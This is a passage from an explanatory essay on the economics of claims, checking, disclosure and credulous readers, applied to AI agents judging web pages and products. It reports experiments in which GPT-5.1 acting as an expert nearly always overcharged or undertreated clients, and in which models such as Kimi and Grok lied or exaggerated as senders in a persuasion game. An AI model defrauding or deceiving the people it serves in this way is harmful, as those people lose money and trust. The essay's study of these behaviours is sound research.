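| Verifiability | about 66% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Liability | about 78% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only liability reliably brought AI clients to the market. Without rules, 44% to 50% of human clients went to an AI expert, compared with 66% who went to a human one. Liability also closed this gap in trust almost entirely.

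Under verifiability, GPT-5.1 clients misread what the experts' prices implied about their motives. Experts with no stated goal charged about 4 for the small treatment and 7 for the large one, which gave them a larger margin on the small one. Clients should have expected to get the small treatment every time, for an average payoff of 1, which is less than they would have had by staying away. All of them came anyway. Self-interested experts charged about 5 and 9, which gave them the same margin on both treatments, and no clients came. The clients' caution was justified, because these experts planned to cheat even though they had nothing to gain by it.

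Erlei and Meub also had the same experts and clients meet for 16 rounds. In some markets, clients could recognize each expert and remember how it had treated them, but couldn't learn from other clients' experiences. The table shows how often experts gave the small treatment for a big problem, beside results from Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's earlier experiment with people.

| Conditions | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, self-interested |
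|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Reputation | 64% | 87% | 100% |
| Verifiability | 53% | 100% | 97% |
| Verifiability and reputation | 36% | 99% | 100% |

Reputation and verifiability made human experts considerably more honest, especially together. They had little effect on GPT-5.1, mainly because the AI clients didn't punish fraud. Most clients stayed away at first, entered the market once competition had lowered prices, and kept returning even when experts cheated them, so the threat of losing future trade couldn't deter fraud. Standard theory predicts that reputation would have no effect here, since everyone knew which round was the last, but it still helped among people.

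Clients of self-interested experts earned a group total of $55 over the 16 rounds when they could recognize the experts, and $160 when they couldn't. Reputation probably didn't harm the clients, because the experts cheated every client with a big problem and charged nearly the same prices in both cases. Most of the difference must come from how many problems happened to be small.

The strong result for liability is also limited, because the experiments made it impossible for experts to leave a problem unsolved, rather than punishing those who did. Erlei notes that real liability rules are imperfectly enforced, and neither experiment tested what AI clients do when an expert might leave a problem unsolved and go unpunished. Erlei and Meub also left liability out of the 16-round markets.

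In another part of Erlei's study, human experts could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its goal. Many chose to maximize the combined payoff of expert and client instead of their own. When clients could see the chosen goal, they favoured those experts, and the market became much more efficient even without other rules. These gains disappeared when the goal was hidden. The experiment guaranteed that the displayed goal was the real one. An ordinary web page that says "our assistant puts your interests first" offers no such guarantee, so the claim needs to carry a penalty for being false, as any other self-description does.

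## When the agent can pay to check

An agent can often check a claim before acting on it instead of relying on later penalties. It can run a software tool on a few test cases, look up a hotel in a public register of inspections or buy a history report on a used car. Each check takes money, time or computation, so the agent won't want to check everything, and owners know this.

### The checking game

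As before, the agent gains 1 by using a sound page, loses *L* by using an unsound one and gets 0 by declining. Checking a claim lowers its payoff by *c* and always reveals the truth. All owners of sound pages make the claim. The owner of an unsound page gains *g* if the agent accepts the page, but loses *F* if the agent checks the claim and finds it false, perhaps because the marketplace then removes the listing. The agent declines pages that make no claim.

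If the agent checked every claim, no owner of an unsound page would lie, and the agent would waste resources on checks that never found anything. If it never checked, all of these owners would lie. In equilibrium, some of them lie and the agent checks some of the claims, at rates that leave the owners indifferent between lying and not lying, and the agent indifferent between checking and not checking. Economists call this a mixed equilibrium.

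Let *x* be the unsound share of the pages that make the claim. Accepting one of them unchecked yields (1 − *x*) − *xL* on average. Checking it first, and accepting it only if it is sound, yields (1 − *x*) − *c*. The two are equal when

*x* = *c*/*L*.

If the agent checks a share *r* of claims, a false one earns its owner (1 − *r*)*g* − *rF* on average. This is zero, the same as staying silent, when

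*r* = *g*/(*g* + *F*).

Suppose half of all pages are sound, *L* is 1, a check costs 0.05, and *g* and *F* are both 1. Then 5% of the pages that make the claim are unsound. Out of 1,000 pages, all 500 sound ones make the claim, and so do about 26 of the 500 unsound ones. The agent checks half of all claims, so it catches about 13 of the false ones and accepts the other 13. It earns 0.474 per page it encounters. It would earn zero by accepting every page or declining every page, and 0.5 if it knew which pages were sound without checking.

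The amount of lying depends only on the agent's stakes, and the rate of checking depends only on the owner's stakes. In the table, one number changes at a time.

| Cost of a check | Loss if caught | Unsound pages that make the claim | Claims the agent checks | False claims accepted per 1,000 pages | Agent's earnings per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 5% | 50% | 13 | 0.474 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1% | 50% | 3 | 0.495 |
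| 0.20 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 63 | 0.375 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 5% | 10% | 24 | 0.474 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.450 |

When checking takes less effort, owners lie less, but the agent doesn't check more often. A larger penalty for being caught makes the agent check less often but doesn't reduce lying. When the penalty rises from 1 to 9, the agent checks a tenth of claims instead of half, so more lies get through. The agent ends up no better off, because the harm from accepting more unsound pages cancels out the effort it saves on checks.

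The political scientist George Tsebelis described the same effect in 1989, and Spengler (2012) applies similar reasoning to bribery. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) calls the effect a paradox that undermines deterrence policy and re-examines it with an evolutionary game theory model.

The paradox depends on the agent deciding afresh whether to check each claim. Suppose its developer instead fixes the share of claims it checks and tells owners what that share is. With a penalty of 1, checking slightly more than half of all claims stops every lie, and the agent earns about 0.488 per page. With a penalty of 9, it needs to check only slightly more than a tenth and earns about 0.498, so a larger penalty does help in this case. But once owners stop lying, the checks no longer find any lies, and a developer looking for savings will be tempted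 to remove the checks.

In the table's last row, an owner caught lying loses nothing. The owner of an unsound page can therefore expect to gain from lying if there is any chance that the agent will skip a check, so every unsound page makes the claim and the claim carries no information. The agent has to check every page and learns only from the checks. In theory, even a tiny penalty changes this. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent still checks 91% of claims, but only 5% of unsound pages make them. Money held in escrow is one way to provide the penalty.

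### When checking isn't worth the cost

A check is worth the most when accepting and declining have the same expected value, which happens when the unsound share is 1/(1 + *L*). Checking then yields *L*/(1 + *L*) − *c*, so if a check costs more than *L*/(1 + *L*), the agent never checks, whatever it believes about the page.

The agent also never checks when a large enough share of pages is sound. Even if every unsound page makes the claim, the unsound share of claimants can't exceed the unsound share of all pages. When the unsound share of all pages is below *c*/*L*, the agent loses less on average by accepting every claim than by checking. The table shows how large the sound share must be.

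| Cost of a check | Never checks above this sound share, if *L* = 1 | If *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 99.4% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 97.8% |
| 0.40 | 60% | 95.6% |
| 0.60 | never checks at all | 93.3% |
| 0.95 | never checks at all | never checks at all |

In such a pool, every owner of an unsound page lies without being caught, so a directory with an excellent reputation can be the easiest place to lie.

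Without a penalty for lying, there is also a lower limit on the share of sound pages at which checking is worthwhile. If each check reduces the agent's payoff by 0.05 and fewer than 5% of pages are sound, the agent loses more by checking than it gains from the few sound pages, so it declines them all. A penalty removes this limit because it keeps most unsound pages from making the claim.

### Choosing what to check

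An owner who wants every sale can't inform the agent just by calling the product good, but the owner's words can still be useful if they guide what the agent checks. Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, study a seller with this motive and a buyer who can check only one attribute before deciding.

Suppose a suitcase costs 0.8. Its wheels and its lock each have an independent one-half chance of being good, and each is worth 1 to the user if it is good. The agent has time to check only one of them. If the seller says nothing, the agent checks one at random and buys the suitcase if that part is good. It buys half the time and gains 0.35 on average.

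If the seller names the better of the two and the agent checks that one, the agent buys whenever at least one is good, which is 75% of the time, and gains 0.40. The seller has no reason to name the worse one, because the agent would find a fault more often. Both sides gain from the hint, even though it is cheap talk.

A good result is weaker evidence of quality when the seller has chosen the test. A suitcase that passes a random check is worth 1.5 on average, but one that passes the check the seller suggested is worth 1.33. If the price is above 1, the agent would rather check the part the seller didn't mention, so the hint stops working. Ball and Gao show that when a product has more attributes, the seller can name the best two or three instead of the single best. These broader hints work at higher prices but lead to fewer sales.

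*Strategic Communication With Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) shows that a receiver who can verify only one of several facts can often learn them all by choosing at random which one to verify. This works if a good impression on one point is worth less to the sender when the other points already look good. It fails if a good impression is worth more in that case, as it is for a hotel when a guest insists on both parking and a lift.

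An agent with several pages to choose from can make fewer checks by having a default. Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman worked out the best such rule in 2014 for someone who has one item to give away and can check each candidate's claim at a cost. An agent using this rule to book a hotel picks a favourite in advance and books it unchecked unless a rival claims a quality above a threshold. If one does, the agent checks whichever hotel makes the highest claim and books it if the claim is true. If quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and a check costs 0.05, the threshold is about 0.32, where the expected gain from finding the better hotel equals the cost of the check. Owners gain nothing by lying, because no exaggerated claim wins a booking without a check.

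Robert Townsend's 1979 model of lending began this line of research. In it, a lender can't see how well the borrower's project did but can pay to find out. The best contract is ordinary debt, in which the borrower pays a fixed sum and the lender investigates only when the borrower reports being unable to pay. An agent can likewise save money by checking only the claims a site's owner would want to fake. If a hotel's owner says on its page that the building has no lift, the agent has little reason to check.

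### When the owner holds the proof

Sometimes the owner already has the evidence and only has to publish it. Suppose every hotel has an official inspection report that gives its exact quality on the scale from 0 to 1. The owner can publish or withhold the report but can't alter it, and wants the agent's estimate to be as high as possible.

If the agent estimated 0.5 for every hotel without a published report, all owners above 0.5 would publish. The silent hotels would then lie between 0 and 0.5, so the agent should estimate 0.25 for them. Owners above 0.25 would then publish, lowering the estimate to 0.125, and so on until only the worst hotel stayed silent. Economists call this *unraveling*. *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) traces it to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. The agent learns everything without paying for any checks, because it assumes the worst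 about anyone who stays silent.

Unraveling stops early if publishing is expensive. If publishing costs an owner as much as a 0.1 drop in the agent's estimate, owners below 0.2 stay silent, and the agent estimates 0.1 for them. An owner at 0.2 gains nothing by publishing, because the estimate of 0.2 minus the cost of 0.1 also leaves 0.1.

It also stops early if the agent doesn't know whether a report exists, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose inspectors have visited a random 75% of hotels, and an owner without a report can't prove that none exists. Owners with a report below 1/3 then withhold it. Their hotels make up a quarter of the total and have an average quality of 1/6. Another quarter have no report and average 1/2. The agent can't tell these groups apart, so it estimates 1/3 for both, and an owner whose report shows exactly 1/3 does equally well by showing or withholding it.

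| Hotels that have a report | Agent's estimate for a silent hotel |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 |

The owner of a bad hotel can withhold evidence and look the same as an owner who has none. An agent should therefore be more suspicious of silence when the evidence is common. If the law requires every hotel to have a fire certificate, a page that doesn't show one deserves much more suspicion than a page that doesn't mention a voluntary noise test. An agent can also look for signs that the evidence exists. If a hotel appears on a public list of inspected hotels, its silence about the inspection would strongly suggest a bad result, even if the list left out the results.

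Owners can also be vague instead of silent. *Lie Detection* models a speaker who wants to be acquitted and an investigator who can pay to verify the speaker's statement. Verification is more reliable when the statement contains more details. Truth-tellers therefore give precise details, while liars sometimes stay vague to avoid exposure. By the same reasoning, a tool description with exact input limits and error codes is more credible than one with a claim of "robust performance", as long as agents sometimes test such details.

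Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, argue that cheaper checks can make public messages vaguer. They model a sender who addresses a large audience whose members have different costs of checking. Bold claims prompt more checking, so the sender makes the message vaguer to discourage it. Their own payoff formula weakens this argument, because under it the sender does best when the audience is certain of the truth and so has a reason to reveal more.

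### When a checked claim supports an unchecked one

An agent often has to rely on claims it can't check, even when it can check others on the same page. Suppose a seller says that a car is reliable, which nobody can verify quickly, and that it has a complete service record, which the agent can verify. Half of such cars are reliable. Of the reliable ones, 80% have a complete record, compared with 30% of the others. If the agent confirms the record, the probability that the car is reliable rises from 50% to 73%. If the record is incomplete, the probability drops to 22%. An agent that would lose twice as much on a bad car as it would gain on a good one needs a probability of at least 67% to buy, so confirming the record is enough to make it buy.

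In this example, the facts are related. Checking one claim can also support an unrelated one by giving evidence that the seller is honest. Suppose half of all sellers are honest and make only true claims, while the rest make every claim, true or not. Each of two unrelated claims is true half the time. When a seller makes both, each is 60% likely to be true. If the agent checks one and it is true, the other becomes 67% likely. If it is false, the seller is dishonest, and the other claim falls to 50%.

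Proof of one favorable fact can make another favorable claim less believable. In some of the used-car listings in *Verification Required*, a more powerful engine tends to go with worse fuel economy, so a seller who proves that the car has the top engine makes a claim of low running costs harder to believe.

Wu gives an example in which hard evidence and cheap talk are enough together but not alone. A firm can hire an applicant for finance or accounting, or reject them. Half the applicants are unskilled, a quarter are financial analysts and a quarter are accountants. The firm gains 1 by putting a skilled person in the right job and loses 2 from any other hire. All applicants prefer finance to accounting and accounting to rejection. Skilled applicants have a degree that proves they are skilled but doesn't show in which field.

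The firm rejects everyone if applicants can only talk. It also rejects them if they can only show the degree, because it would be guessing between the two jobs. But if applicants show the degree and also name a job, there is one equilibrium in which all the analysts and half of the accountants ask for finance. The other half of the accountants ask for accounting, and the firm hires them all, since only an accountant would ask for that job. Two thirds of the applicants who ask for finance are analysts, which leaves the firm indifferent between hiring and rejecting these applicants, and it hires half of them. The degree keeps out unskilled applicants, who would otherwise ask for whichever job the firm was filling.

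An agent choosing software could use an independent test in the same way. If the test shows that a tool works but not which documents it handles best, the developer's statement that it handles invoices better than contracts can become worth considering.

### Checks that sometimes miss

A real check can miss false claims. Suppose the check in the first example catches only a share *d* of them. The agent then has to check *g*/(*d*(*g* + *F*)) of claims to deter lying. If *d* is 80% and the other numbers stay the same, it checks 62.5% of claims instead of half, and 6.25% of claimants are unsound instead of 5%. If the check misses more than half of false claims, even checking every claim can't deter owners from lying, because they still gain from it on average.

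In other models, the only penalty for a detected lie is that the receiver stops believing it. Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, shows that when interests partly align, this penalty can be enough for the receiver to learn the full truth, even if it detects lies less than half the time.

Suppose the hotel owner from earlier, who wants the estimate to be 0.12 above the truth, has a hotel of quality 0.60. If the owner tells the truth, the estimate is 0.12 lower than the owner wants, a loss of 0.014. If the owner claims 0.72 and the agent believes it, the loss is zero. But if the agent detects the lie and assumes the worst, its estimate is 0 and the loss is 0.52. Lying is therefore worse for the owner than telling the truth once the chance of detection exceeds about 3%. The owner of a hotel of quality 0.02 has much less to lose from being caught, because an estimate of 0 is almost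 accurate. The chance of detection would have to exceed 73% to deter that owner.

The same asymmetry appears in a 2018 model by Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas, in which senders always want the receiver's estimate to be higher. Senders with moderate or good facts tell the truth, because a detected lie would make them look like the worst. But those with the worst facts have little to lose, so they claim to be among the best. The receiver therefore has to discount the highest claims, including the true ones.

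In both previous models, the chance of detection is fixed. In *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022), the receiver decides whether to pay for each check. When all levels of quality are equally likely, the equilibrium that is best for the receiver divides senders into three groups. The best senders make precise, true claims. The worst senders copy them, so the receiver checks some of these claims at random. Those in the middle all make the same vague claim, which the receiver never checks because these senders are too similar for telling them apart to be worth the cost. As in the checking game, the receiver checks only if the cost is low and its initial expectations aren't too high.

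The information from the checks is worth exactly what the checks cost, so the receiver gains only because the threat of a check deters lies. The same is true in the checking game, where the agent earns 0.474 per page. It would earn the same amount if it accepted all those claims unchecked while owners still expected it to check half of them.

Sadakane and Tam also find that the receiver can do better with a check that only shows whether the claim is false than with an equally expensive check that reveals the truth. If the agent discovers a hotel's exact quality, an owner who lied still gets the estimate the hotel deserves, so he loses nothing by lying. If the agent learns only that "9 out of 10" is false, it can assume that the hotel is one of the worst, so the owner of an average hotel won't risk lying.

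### How a committed sender can cancel out detection

Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, reach a less encouraging conclusion about a sender who commits to a policy in advance, such as a company whose software writes thousands of listings by a fixed rule. Suppose a third of the company's products are sound, and agents buy only when a product is at least 50% likely to be sound. If agents can't detect lies, the company calls all its sound products sound, and half of its unsound ones too. A product called sound is then exactly 50% likely to be sound, so agents buy it.

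If agents can detect a quarter of lies, the company lies about two thirds of its unsound products instead of half. The number of undetected lies and both sides' payoffs stay the same. The company can offset better detection this way until agents detect half of all lies, at which point it lies about every unsound product. Agents benefit only from detecting more than half, so they shouldn't pay for an improvement from 10% to 40%.

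When there are more than two possible levels of quality, lie detection has no effect on either side's payoff, however accurate it is, because a detected lie rules out only one level. If the policy binds the sender only some of the time, better detection can leave the receiver worse off. In the same example, if the policy binds a third of the time, the receiver does better when it detects slightly less than 25% of lies than when it detects slightly more.

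These results assume that detected lies carry no penalty and that senders can bind themselves to a policy. The first assumption fails for a shop that the marketplace will remove for lying, and the second fails for an owner who can reword a page at any time. The results still suggest that testing a lie detector on claims written before it existed can be misleading, because owners may lie more once they know about it.

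### Language models with a budget for checks

*Verification Required* tests how language models handle these choices in a game called MixTalk. One model, the sender, knows the true value of 12 or 24 attributes, each rated from 0 to 4. It may play a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or the seller of a used car. It chooses which attributes to make claims about, pays for each claim and adds a short persuasive statement. The other model, the receiver, can check some claims before it estimates all the attributes. Only half of the attributes can be checked, checks cost money, and the receiver is limited to between two and eight checks, depending on the version of the game. Some checks are unreliable. If a reliable check proves a claim false, the sender loses everything it would have earned by persuasion.

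Five models from 2025 played both roles against one another in 30 versions of the game. The table shows averages over all of them. A receiver's payoff is roughly its accuracy minus what it spent on checks.

| Model | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver | Receiver's accuracy | Spent on checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
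| GPT-5 mini | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.46 | −0.09 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.27 |

The paper concludes that the better a model is as a sender, the worse it tends to be as a receiver. Four of the five models fit this pattern, but GPT-4.1 mini, the only one that doesn't reason before answering, did poorly in both roles. With so few models, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. All five were also about equally accurate as receivers, so they differed in that role mostly in how much they spent on checks. GPT-4.1 mini estimated the attributes almost as well as the others but paid two to four times as much for checks. In other experiments, some models had the opposite fault and didn't make checks they easily could have.

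As senders, most models distorted uncheckable attributes more than checkable ones. Kimi also lied heavily about checkable attributes, which worked when there were 12 attributes, but receivers caught it more often when there were 24. Gemini left out attributes that made up at least half of the total importance weight and gave almost no justification, which made receivers more suspicious. GPT-4.1 mini never lied, and its payoff as a sender was only 0.06 below the best.

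The researchers then changed the rules for one pair, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. In the cheap-talk version, claims were free and the receiver couldn't check them. In the disclosure version, the receiver saw the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned.

| Version | What the sender did | How the receiver did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Lied and exaggerated far more | Least accurate, and most suspicious of true claims |
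| Mixed | Combined true claims, lies and omissions | In between |
| Disclosure | Almost stopped lying, but left out unfavourable attributes | Most accurate |

These changes are in the direction the theory predicts, but disclosure didn't unravel. The sender kept quiet about bad attributes, and the receiver evidently didn't penalize silence enough to stop it. One pair of models can't show how general this is, and the cheap-talk version changed both the price of claims and whether they could be checked at once.

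Finally, the researchers tried to get Grok to spend less on checks when it was the receiver. They found the receiver that had earned the most in each round of the tournament, and calculated how often these winners checked each kind of claim and how much they spent in total. They added these figures to Grok's prompt, along with a spending limit 25% above the winners' average. Grok's spending on checks fell by 3% in the versions with 12 attributes and by 19% in those with 24, without making its estimates less accurate. Its payoff rose by 0.8% and 6.5%, respectively.

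The senders in this test had written their messages before Grok received the guidance, so they couldn't respond to the change. In the checking game, owners lie more when they expect fewer checks. Some of Grok's savings might therefore disappear once senders noticed that it was checking less, especially if they could also learn which claims it no longer checked.

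## Credulous agents, sceptical agents and inflated claims

An agent that can't check a claim may be *credulous*, taking the claim literally without asking why the page's owner made it. A sophisticated agent knows how owners write and works back from the claim to the truth. Most pages have readers of both kinds, so an owner who writes one text for all of them has to allow for the mix. In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) work out what such an owner writes and find that even a few credulous readers can make claims far more informative to the sophisticated ones.

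Suppose a laptop's page says how many hours its battery lasts, and a share *a* of agents are credulous. The laptop's price depends on the average estimate among all agents, and the maker wants that average to be *b* hours above the truth. If the average were any higher, returns would cost the maker more than the higher price brings in.

If the battery really lasts *q* hours and the page says *m*, credulous agents estimate *m*. Sophisticated agents, if they can decode the claim, estimate *q*. The maker therefore wants *am* + (1 − *a*)*q* to equal *q* + *b*, which gives

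*m* = *q* + *b*/*a*.

Suppose *b* is 1 and the true battery life is 8 hours. If half of the agents are credulous, the maker claims 10 hours. Credulous agents believe it, sophisticated ones subtract 2, and the average estimate is 9 hours, exactly what the maker wants. If only 10% are credulous, the maker inflates the claim by 10 hours instead of 2, to 18. The average estimate is again 9, because 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 8 = 9. The maker gets its ideal average in both cases, so it has no reason to claim anything else. Kartik and colleagues prove that no other equilibrium reveals the truth through claims that rise smoothly with it.

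The page misleads credulous agents by *b*/*a*, so their estimates get worse as their share of all agents falls. The average squared error over all agents, *b*²/*a*, also grows. With *b* = 1, it rises from 2 when half the agents are credulous to 10 when a tenth are. Making an agent more sophisticated therefore protects the developer's own users but worsens the estimates that other people get from agents that are still credulous.

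The same inflation results if the maker and the sophisticated agents keep adjusting to each other. If everyone believed the page, the maker would add 1 hour. Once the sophisticated half subtracts that hour, the average estimate is only half an hour too high, so the maker raises the inflation to 1.5 hours. The sophisticated agents then subtract 1.5, the maker raises it to 1.75, and the inflation approaches 2. Without credulous agents, it would grow by an hour each time, without limit.

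People tend to stop after a few of these steps. Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, tracked senders' eyes in a game like Cai and Wang's. They found some senders who told the truth, some who expected to be believed, and some who expected receivers to subtract the bias. Senders tended to look at the payoffs that mattered for their own level of reasoning.

The language models tested by Hasani Balyani and colleagues stopped at the first step and reported the truth plus *b*. In this model, that is the best reply when every reader is credulous and *a* is 1. Neither paper reports this link, which is inferred from the formula, and it doesn't show that the language models were treating readers as credulous.

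### How credulity makes talk costly

In pure cheap talk, a claim affects the owner only through what agents infer from it. When some agents are credulous, the literal wording also matters because they take it at face value. Suppose half of the agents are credulous and each laptop maker wants the average estimate of battery life to be 1 hour above the truth. The maker of an 8-hour laptop achieves this by claiming 10 hours, since credulous agents estimate 10 and sophisticated ones 8, for an average of 9. To pass off a 7-hour laptop as an 8-hour one, its maker must also claim 10 hours. The average is again 9, but that is 2 hours above the truth, which is more than the maker wanted.

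The maker therefore loses more by making the claim when it is false, which lets the claim work as a signal. Credulous agents play the same role here as lying costs did in Kartik's model. They also tie claims to their usual meanings. A code in which low numbers stood for long battery lives would no longer serve the maker as well as the usual one, because credulous agents would read the numbers literally.

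The owner does less well when facing a single agent that is credulous with probability *a*, because only one of the two estimates will occur and the owner can't average them. In Kartik and colleagues' example, the owner again claims the truth plus *b*/*a*. With *b* = 1 and *a* = 0.5, the maker of the 8-hour laptop writes 10, and the agent estimates either 8 or 10, each an hour from the maker's ideal of 9. A slightly higher claim would help with a sophisticated agent exactly as much as it would hurt with a credulous one.

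The maker's expected loss is *b*²(1/*a* − 1), which is 1 when *a* is 0.5 and 9 when *a* is 0.1. In the second case, the maker would lose only 1 if it could commit to telling the truth.

A page with many readers can fit either case. It fits the first if the price depends on average opinion, and the second if each disappointed buyer returns a laptop. Kartik and colleagues note that in the second case the agent doesn't have to be credulous, as long as the owner thinks it might be. Inflated claims can therefore persist even after every agent has learned to decode them.

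In the first case, the owner has no reason to reduce its bias, because it already gets the average it wants. Kartik and colleagues use this to explain why the law might have to separate banks' research from their investment business. If every investor were sophisticated, a bank's bias would only make its research less credible, so the bank would gain by making the separation itself.

### A scale that stops at five stars

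The formula assumes that claims can rise without limit. A page can overstate a battery's life by 10 hours, but it can't credibly give a hotel 7 stars out of 5. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) studies claims on a scale with a maximum, made to a single receiver who may be credulous.

Suppose hotels rate themselves from 0 to 5 stars, true quality is equally likely to be anywhere on that scale, and owners have a bias of half a star. If half of the agents are credulous, owners want to add one star, which is impossible for a hotel above 4. In equilibrium, hotels below 3.8 add one star and the rest claim 5. Sophisticated agents learn the exact quality of hotels that add one star and estimate 4.4 for those that claim 5.

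At 3.8, the owner's ideal estimate is 4.3. Claiming 4.8 leads to an estimate of 3.8 or 4.8, each half a star away from the ideal. Claiming 5 leads to an estimate of 4.4 or 5, which are 0.1 and 0.7 away. The average squared loss is 0.25 for both claims, so the owner is indifferent between them.

| Credulous agents | Stars added below the cutoff | Hotels that claim 5 | Squared error of credulous agents | Squared error of sophisticated agents |
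|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | above 4.5 | 0.23 | – |
| 80% | 0.63 | above 4.23 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 1 | above 3.8 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 1.67 | above 3.23 | 2.16 | 0.09 |
| 0% | two vague categories | – | – | 0.77 |

As credulous agents become rarer, more hotels claim 5 stars and both kinds of agent make larger errors. Ottaviani and Squintani therefore warn that educating credulous receivers can lead senders to convey less information. Reducing the senders' bias doesn't have this drawback.

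A market of only credulous agents even does better than a market of only sophisticated ones, because a steady exaggeration of half a star does less harm than two vague categories. But in any mixed market, a sophisticated agent does much better than a credulous one, so no developer would choose to make its own agent credulous.

With 10% credulous agents, owners would want to add five stars, the full length of the scale, so this pattern can't exist. When credulous agents are rare, the vague categories of pure cheap talk can persist, but sophisticated agents must then take a claim slightly below the expected one as a sign of higher quality, which Ottaviani and Squintani find somewhat implausible.

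The upper limit matters less on a longer scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, with the same bias of 0.5 and half of the agents credulous, only hotels above 98.8 would make the same claim. The problem would disappear if credulous agents believed impossible claims such as "6 stars out of 5", because owners could then keep adding stars.

Real senders do cluster near the top of the scale. Ottaviani and Squintani point out that in Cai and Wang's experiment, senders with a large bias named the highest number 57% of the time. Wang and colleagues give the example of Henry Blodget, an analyst at the investment bank Merrill Lynch, who gave no internet stock either of the two lowest ratings on a five-point scale during the technology bubble of 1999 to 2001. In *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), senders with the same motive to exaggerate give naive readers an exaggerated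 number, capped at the end of the scale, but give readers who use Bayes' rule only coarse intervals.

A bolder claim can even justify a lower estimate. *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers* (Chen, 2011) considers a market in which some senders always tell the truth and some receivers always believe what they are told. Claims again cluster at the top, and sophisticated receivers may respond to a more aggressive claim with a more moderate action. For example, if most hotels that claim 5 stars are exaggerating but many that claim 4.8 are honest, an agent may do well to prefer a hotel that claims 4.8. Exaggerating owners don't all switch to 4.8, because credulous agents still give a higher estimate to a hotel that claims 5.

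For a claim to be informative, the owner must also lose something when an agent's estimate is too high. A shop that wants every sale loses nothing from a high estimate, so it will make the highest claim that credulous agents believe, whatever it sells, and sophisticated agents will learn nothing from the claim.

### When agents don't know how much pages exaggerate

To work out the true figure behind a claim, an agent needs to know both the page owner's bias and the share of agents that are credulous. Suppose a battery maker with a bias of 1 says on its page that a battery lasts 18 hours. If 10% of agents are credulous, the true figure is 8 hours, but if half are, it is 16. An agent that misjudges the share can make a large error even if it knows the maker's bias exactly.

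Biases can also vary between pages. Suppose half of all makers want the average estimate to be correct, and the other half want it to be 2 hours too high. Half of the agents are credulous, and the other half are sophisticated but can't tell the two kinds of maker apart. If battery lives are spread evenly over a wide range, the unbiased makers add 1 hour to the true figure and the biased makers add 3. Sophisticated agents subtract the average inflation, which is still 2 hours.

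Sophisticated agents therefore underestimate the unbiased makers' laptops by an hour and overestimate the others by an hour. Unbiased makers have to exaggerate because sophisticated agents would otherwise underestimate their laptops by 2 hours. Exaggerating by an hour makes credulous agents' estimates an hour too high, which balances the sophisticated agents' error and makes the average estimate correct.

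Higher stakes can worsen this confusion. If the biased makers wanted the average to be 4 hours too high instead of 2, sophisticated agents would be off by 2 hours instead of 1. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, find a similar effect when senders differ in how easily they can game a signal. As the stakes rise, the signal reveals more about the senders' ability to game it and less about the quality that receivers care about. The paper also shows that letting more observers see a signal can make it less informative for those who already saw it.

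### Decoding, discounting and refusal

An agent that doubts a claim can respond in three ways. *Decoding* means subtracting the expected inflation, *discounting* means giving every claim less weight, and *refusal* means ignoring all claims. Suppose the average laptop battery lasts 8 hours and every page overstates battery life by 2 hours. The table shows the estimates for three laptops.

| Agent's response | 6-hour laptop, page says 8 | 8-hour laptop, page says 10 | 10-hour laptop, page says 12 |
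|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Decoding: subtract 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Discounting: go halfway from 8 to the claim | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Refusal: always estimate 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Decoding keeps all the information. Sobel notes more generally that lies need not block information if the receiver fully anticipates them. But decoding is unfair to a page that doesn't inflate its claims, because it turns a true "10 hours" into an estimate of 8.

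Discounting preserves the order of the laptops but makes the differences between them look smaller. It also doesn't protect agents from inflation if owners expect the discount and can raise their claims to match. Kartik and colleagues allow for partly credulous receivers, who suspect exaggeration but correct for it by a fixed rule. If half of the agents take 20% off every claim and the rest decode, the page for the 8-hour laptop lists 12.5 hours instead of 10, and the agents that take 20% off still estimate 10.

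Discounting is more useful when an agent knows the average inflation but not how much a particular page exaggerates. After subtracting the average from the page's claim, the agent should move its prior estimate only part of the way towards the result. Frankel and Kartik (2022) explain in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that giving claims less weight than they seem to deserve may even help, because page owners then have less reason to manipulate them.

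Suppose true battery life varies with a standard deviation of 2 hours. Makers differ in how easily they can exaggerate, and each exaggerates in proportion to the weight that agents give to claims. The exaggeration has a standard deviation of 2.8 hours at full weight and 1.4 hours at half weight. If agents subtract the average exaggeration but then give claims full weight, their average squared error is 8, twice what it would be if they ignored claims. If they keep choosing the best weight for the current pages, the weight settles at 0.59, with an error of 1.64. Fixing the weight at 0.5 reduces the error to 1.5.

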